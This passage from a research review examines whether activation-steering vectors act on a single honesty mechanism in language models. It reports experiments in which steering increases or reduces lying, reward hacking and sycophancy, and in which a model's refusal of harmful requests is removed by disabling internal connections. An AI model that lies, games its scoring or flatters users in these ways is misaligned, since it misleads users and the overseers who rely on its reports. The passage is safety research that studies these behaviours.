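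| Prompts and kind of deception | Unsteered | Away, instructed vector | Away, spontaneous vector | Towards, instructed vector | Towards, spontaneous vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous, fabrication | 6.2 | 1.3 | 3.6 | 84.8 | 45.9 |
| Spontaneous, omission | 49.7 | 17.4 | 14.0 | 75.5 | 87.8 |
| Instructed, fabrication | 92.8 deceptive, 0.0 honest | 6.9 | 37.8 | 78.3 | 22.4 |
| Instructed, omission | 80.2 deceptive, 1.1 honest | 14.3 | 40.2 | 82.1 | 80.9 |

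The vectors transfer, but unevenly. On prompts that ordered the model to make things up, the score was 37.8 with the spontaneous vector for fabrication and 6.9 with the instructed one. Luikham suggests that explicit instructions leave a stronger trace in the activations, so vectors built from them have a larger effect. Fabrication and omission had separate vectors, so the experiment tests transfer between reasons for lying, not between ways of lying. Both kinds of prompt supplied the relevant fact, which makes them closer to some parts of MASK than to a trivia test.

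Other transfer results are weaker. Ying and colleagues note that Panickssery and colleagues' sycophancy vectors changed TruthfulQA scores only slightly. In Ying and colleagues' own steering test, the general truth direction did harm.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) reports lie rates in six stories at different strengths of steering with a vector for reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. Steering towards reward hacking generally increased lying, but the correlation between steering strength and lie rate ranged from 0.07 to 0.92 across the stories. In the story with the highest correlation, the lie rate rose from 10% at strength −16 to 45% at +12. In the story with the lowest, about a résumé, it was 90% at −16 and 75% at +12. Each rate comes from 20 samples, so some of the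 differences are noise, but the results still suggest that the same steering can affect lying a lot in one situation and hardly at all in another.

### Whether the model uses what the vector changes

The last premise is about how the model produces its answers without steering. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) shows what evidence of use would look like. It separates three effects an edit can have: changing the answer directly, changing how later layers respond, or changing a value that the model then computes with.

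They demonstrated the strongest of these on a model with 7 billion parameters that they had fine-tuned to follow a sequence of moves and write down the current state after each one. Part of the state was a hidden bit that depended on the order of the moves. The test had three steps:

1. At one written state, change the activation so that it encodes the opposite bit, and leave the visible text as it is.
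2. Let the model process the next move and write the next state.
3. Repeat with a different next move, and see whether the next state changes to match.

The next state followed the altered bit in 80% of cases on one version of the task and 91% on the other, compared with about 2% after random edits of the same kind. The next state also changed with the move, whereas an edit that merely favoured one answer would have produced that answer regardless of the move.

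Shih and colleagues then tested ordinary steering on two word tasks, putting verbs into the past tense with Qwen2.5-7B and translating English into Spanish with Llama-3.1-8B. The prompts contained scrambled examples, and the vector was meant to restore the task. For comparison, they measured the gain from copying in the activations from a prompt with correct examples at every remaining layer. Steering achieved 54% of that gain in Qwen and 82% in Llama, but the vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical difference between the two prompts' activations. Scaled down to that length, they achieved less than 2%. Copying in the correct activation at only the steered layer did no better.

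The vectors therefore changed the answer without putting the model into the state it would normally have reached at that layer. When the prompt reassigned the output labels, part of the effect stayed with the same label. Neither task involves honesty, and the researchers picked one setting per model where steering worked well. The natural state could also be spread over several tokens or layers, and copying it at one place would miss that.

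Sycophancy is a closer test. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, ran Qwen2.5-7B on the same questions with an instruction to be sycophantic and an instruction not to be. They took the activation from the sycophantic run, $h^+$, and replaced only its component along the sycophancy direction $v$ (scaled to length 1) with the value from the other run, $h^-$:

$$h' = h^+ + v\,(v \cdot (h^- - h^+))$$

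The swap removed only 29.7% of the difference that the instructions made to the model's preference between a sycophantic and a normal answer. It would have removed nearly all of it if the model's sycophancy depended on this direction alone. Replacing everything except that component removed 48.5%, and replacing the whole activation removed 80.8%. Steering along the same direction still cut the sycophancy of written replies from 80.2 to 38.7 on a judge's scale, so the direction gave strong control over the behaviour even though it carried less than a third of what normally produced it.

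The result for refusal was different. The researchers removed the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests by disabling the 3,000 connections in earlier layers that contributed most to the refusal direction. Restoring only the value along that direction recovered 94.2% of the loss.

The best available support for a single honesty mechanism comes from refusal, where one direction can carry nearly all of the behaviour's signal in at least one model. Honesty could be similar, but sycophancy, which is much closer to dishonesty than refusal is, did not turn out that way. The gains on MASK and TruthfulQA are not evidence either way, because they only measure how steering changes the answers.

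### Whether reversals refute a single mechanism

The opposite argument is that a model has no single honesty mechanism, because a vector acting on one would push every input towards honesty, and steering vectors push many inputs the other way.

The argument needs an extra assumption, that the vector acted on the mechanism properly. Without it, a reversal shows only that either the mechanism or the vector is at fault. Three faults in the vector would produce the same pattern:

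- *Bad extraction.* The examples may differ in something other than honesty, or researchers may read them at the wrong token. Luikham got the strongest steering from vectors taken at the last token of the prompt, and weaker steering from vectors taken at the tokens of the reply.
- *The wrong layer.* Gadgil and colleagues found that the best layer differed from question to question, so a fixed layer will be a poor choice for some of them.
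- *The wrong strength.* In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), researchers added a dishonesty direction to honest models and counted wrong answers on TruthfulQA. A pilot produced negligible or inconsistent effects across architectures, which led them to recalibrate the strength. A model pushed too hard also gives wrong answers for reasons unrelated to honesty.

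Reversals are therefore weak evidence that a model has several honesty mechanisms. Suppose a researcher expects a crude vector to reverse on some inputs in 95 out of 100 experiments if the model has several mechanisms, and in 80 out of 100 if it has one. Seeing reversals multiplies the odds in favour of several mechanisms by 95/80, or about 1.2, which would raise a starting probability of 50% to about 54%.

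But a researcher who blames every reversal on a flawed vector can't then treat every success as evidence about a single honesty mechanism, because a flawed vector could also succeed by accident, for instance by making the model refuse to answer.

### Why many vectors can produce the same behaviour

Even a vector that works perfectly might not be the model's honesty direction. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour can't single out one vector, because infinitely many others would produce the same outputs. Their proof has four steps:

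1. For a small push, the change in the model's output scores is approximately $\lambda J v$. Here $J$ is a matrix that lists how much each score changes for a small change in each number of the activation.
2. Suppose the later layers ignore some direction $v_0$, so that $J v_0 = 0$.
3. Then adding any multiple $\beta$ of $v_0$ to the steering vector makes no difference to the scores: $J(v + \beta v_0) = Jv$.
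4. Since $\beta$ can be any number, infinitely many vectors have the same effect as $v$, and nearly all of them point in a different direction.

For example, suppose activations have three numbers, and the later layers use the first two and ignore the third. Adding (1, 1, 0) then has the same effect on the output as adding (1, 1, 7), although the cosine similarity of the two vectors is only 0.20.

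The result holds only if such an ignored direction exists. Models have many more output scores than numbers in an activation, so there may be no direction that the later layers ignore completely. They would also have to ignore the same direction on every prompt, even though $J$ changes from prompt to prompt. The proof also holds only while the response to the push is close to linear.

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the idea on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B with vectors for five traits, including truthfulness. They added random vectors at right angles to the steering vector and had classifiers score the replies. They measured the difference in scores with Cohen's $d$, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and counted anything below 0.2 as negligible. For truthfulness, the average $d$ over ten random vectors was 0.085 in Llama and 0.092 in Qwen.

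They also compared the difference of means with a vector from principal component analysis of the same examples. In Llama the two truthfulness vectors were almost at right angles, with a cosine of 0.08, but their effects differed by only 0.11 on the same scale.

These experiments support the theory less than Venkatesh and Kurapath suggest. They compare two steered versions of the model with each other, so two vectors that both had very little effect would also pass. The truthfulness scores came from a general text classifier, which is a poor measure of whether a statement is true. In a separate test, on prompts like those used to build the vector, Cohen's $d$ for truthfulness was about 0.7, which is far from negligible. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to the classifier's variance, but a noisier score should normally make $d$ smaller.

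The output scores are more informative. If the later layers ignored the added random vector, it would hardly change the scores for the next token. For truthfulness in Qwen, steering changed the scores by a distance of 113, and adding a random vector of the same length at right angles to the steering vector changed them by a further 118. In Llama, the distances were 206 and 121. The paper stresses that adding a random vector always changed the scores less than replacing the steering vector with a random one. But replacing the vector moves the activation about 1.41 times as far, so the ratio of the two changes would be about 0.71 even if every direction mattered equally. The ratios were 0.67 to 0.73 for Qwen and 0.47 to 0.68 for Llama, so the Llama results are more compatible with some directions mattering less.

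Other experiments show more clearly that different vectors can produce similar behaviour, whether or not the later layers ignore the difference between them. In Shih and colleagues' past-tense task, a vector built for a different task produced 67% of the reference effect in Qwen, compared with 54% for the vector built for the past-tense task. Luikham's fabrication vectors from instructed and spontaneous prompts had a cosine of only 0.05 at the last prompt token, but both reduced fabrication in both settings. Luikham reports that cosine for layer 35, slightly above the steered layers.

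A successful steering vector doesn't show that the model uses that direction to represent honesty, since a quite different vector might have raised honesty scores just as much. Similarly, honesty vectors from two domains could point in different directions even if the model has a single mechanism, because the vectors may differ mainly in parts that have little effect.

Testing is also difficult because two vectors can have the same effect on every prompt in a benchmark but different effects on a new one, where the later layers respond to something they ignored before. Venkatesh and Kurapath describe the limit as "representational, not functional", meaning that steering can still work, but its success doesn't reveal what the vector represents. Reversals, by contrast, are facts about behaviour, so they hold whichever of the equivalent vectors a researcher uses.

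### A protocol that rejected a convincing direction

Some apparent directions are only artefacts of small samples. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, looked for the direction along which a model gives in to a user. They asked Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B trivia questions, then replied with one of four scripted objections, such as "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When the first answer was correct, Qwen switched to a wrong one in 41.8% of cases and Llama in 43.1%.

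The researchers recorded the activation just before the second answer and took the difference of means between cases where the model gave in and cases where it held firm. In a pilot with 52 cases from 13 questions, this direction separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.81. That looks like a discovery. But each activation in Qwen has 1,536 numbers, about 30 for every case, and with so many numbers a difference of means can separate almost any labelling of the examples that produced it. The validation protocol has four parts:

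1. Score the cases from each question with a direction built from the other questions only. Leaving out single cases isn't enough, because the four conversations about a question share the same beginning.
2. Shuffle the labels within each question 20 times and repeat the whole procedure, to see what score meaningless labels produce.
3. Run the same procedure on a difference that certainly exists, here whether the prompt contains an objection at all.
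4. Fix the pass mark in advance. The direction had to reach an AUROC of 0.70 and also beat the average shuffled score by two standard deviations.

In the pilot, the first check alone reduced the AUROC from 0.81 to 0.53. With the full sample, the best layer's AUROC was 0.582 in Qwen, just above the 0.574 needed to beat the shuffled labels, and 0.548 in Llama, below the 0.581 needed there. Both fell well short of 0.70. The control direction scored 1.000 in both models, so the procedure could find a strong direction when there was one.

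Using this protocol, Aamir and Bin Adil therefore rejected the claim that these models have a usable linear signal of capitulation at that token. The result doesn't rule out every form of representation, and they point out that larger models, individual attention heads or several directions together might carry a signal. They never steered with the direction because it failed.

That last decision is open to challenge. In Luikham's study, a probe at the last prompt token barely distinguished spontaneous deception from honesty (AUROC 0.60, below the 0.70 pass mark), yet the vectors taken at that token steered best. The model there was much larger and the task different, but the result suggests that vectors can steer well even when taken from a token where a probe performs poorly. The pass mark is a reasonable test of whether a direction encodes a behaviour, but a less reliable test of whether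 the direction can change it.

Truthfulness vectors, especially those built from a few dozen examples, need the same safeguards. Grading can also distort the results. Aamir and Bin Adil undercounted capitulation by about 18 percentage points in Qwen and 24 in Llama when they marked an answer correct if it contained the right words. For example, "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus" counted as correct because it contains the right answer, "Mars".

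### Three hypotheses and their predictions

The two arguments treat one mechanism and no mechanism as the only options. Three hypotheses cover the evidence better, and they make different predictions:

| Hypothesis | Reversals | Transfer between domains | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared honesty mechanism | Become rarer with a better vector, layer and strength, and don't depend on the subject | A vector from one domain works in the others, including domains that played no part in building it | Rise only where the model doesn't know the answer |
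| Several domain-specific mechanisms | Cluster by kind of question, and disappear only with a vector built for that kind | Strong within a domain, weak or negative outside it | No general prediction, since they may rise in one domain and fall in another |
| A general tendency to caution | Concentrate where the honest answer is a firm statement, such as confirming a fact | Broad, because a cautious model makes fewer false statements on any subject | Rise everywhere, including where the model knows the answer |

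Broad transfer is the most impressive result of honesty steering, but it is consistent with both a shared honesty mechanism and a general tendency to caution. Measuring how often the steered model refuses questions it can answer separates the two explanations. Some truthfulness vectors reduced these refusals and others increased them.

The smaller MASK gains on invented statistics are some evidence against the explanation that steering works by making the model more cautious. A more cautious model should do well where the honest response is to decline, though the unsteered model may have had less room to improve there. Luikham's reduction in omissions is also evidence against this explanation.

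The main evidence for domain-specific mechanisms is failed transfer, which doesn't rule out a general direction. The uneven results across the six reward-hacking stories are consistent with domain-specific mechanisms, but also with a single mechanism that some stories engage more than others.

More than one of these hypotheses can also be partly true. A model might have a shared mechanism for reporting facts it knows and a separate one for resisting a user's opinion, and a steering vector might affect both while also making the model somewhat more cautious.

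### How far a safety argument could rely on steering

Suppose a developer tests a steered model on 300 prompts, 50 for each of six kinds of lie, and finds no dishonest replies. Actual results are nowhere near that good. A system with a failure rate of about $3/n$ would still pass $n$ independent tests without a failure 5% of the time.

If the model has one shared mechanism and the vector controls it, the developer can pool all 300 tests and get an upper bound of about 1%. The result would also be evidence about a seventh kind of lie, but only if the vector works on inputs unlike those tested. A vector that matches the mechanism's effect on the tested prompts may not match it elsewhere.

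With domain-specific mechanisms, only 50 tests apply to each kind of lie, so the bound is about 6% for each. The tests give no bound for a seventh kind. The developer would need a list of every kind of lie the model might tell, which nobody has.

If the vector only makes the model cautious, the tests are evidence that the model rarely states falsehoods, but not that it will volunteer the truth. For example, a steered model asked about a fault in its own code might decline to comment, which protects the user only if they treat the refusal as a warning.

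The developer doesn't know which hypothesis is true, so the weight of the tests depends on how likely each one is. Suppose the developer gives the shared mechanism a probability of 30%, and assumes that otherwise steering does nothing for a new kind of lie, on which the unsteered model is honest half of the time. The expected share of honest replies is then

$$0.3 \times 0.99 + 0.7 \times 0.5 \approx 0.65$$

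A perfect result on 300 tests raises the expected honesty on an untested kind of lie from 50% to 65%. Ten thousand more tests of the same six kinds would add less than one point, because they would reduce uncertainty about those kinds but barely change the 30% probability of a single honesty mechanism. Better evidence about the mechanism would matter far more. If that probability were 90%, the same 300 tests would raise the expected honesty to 94%.
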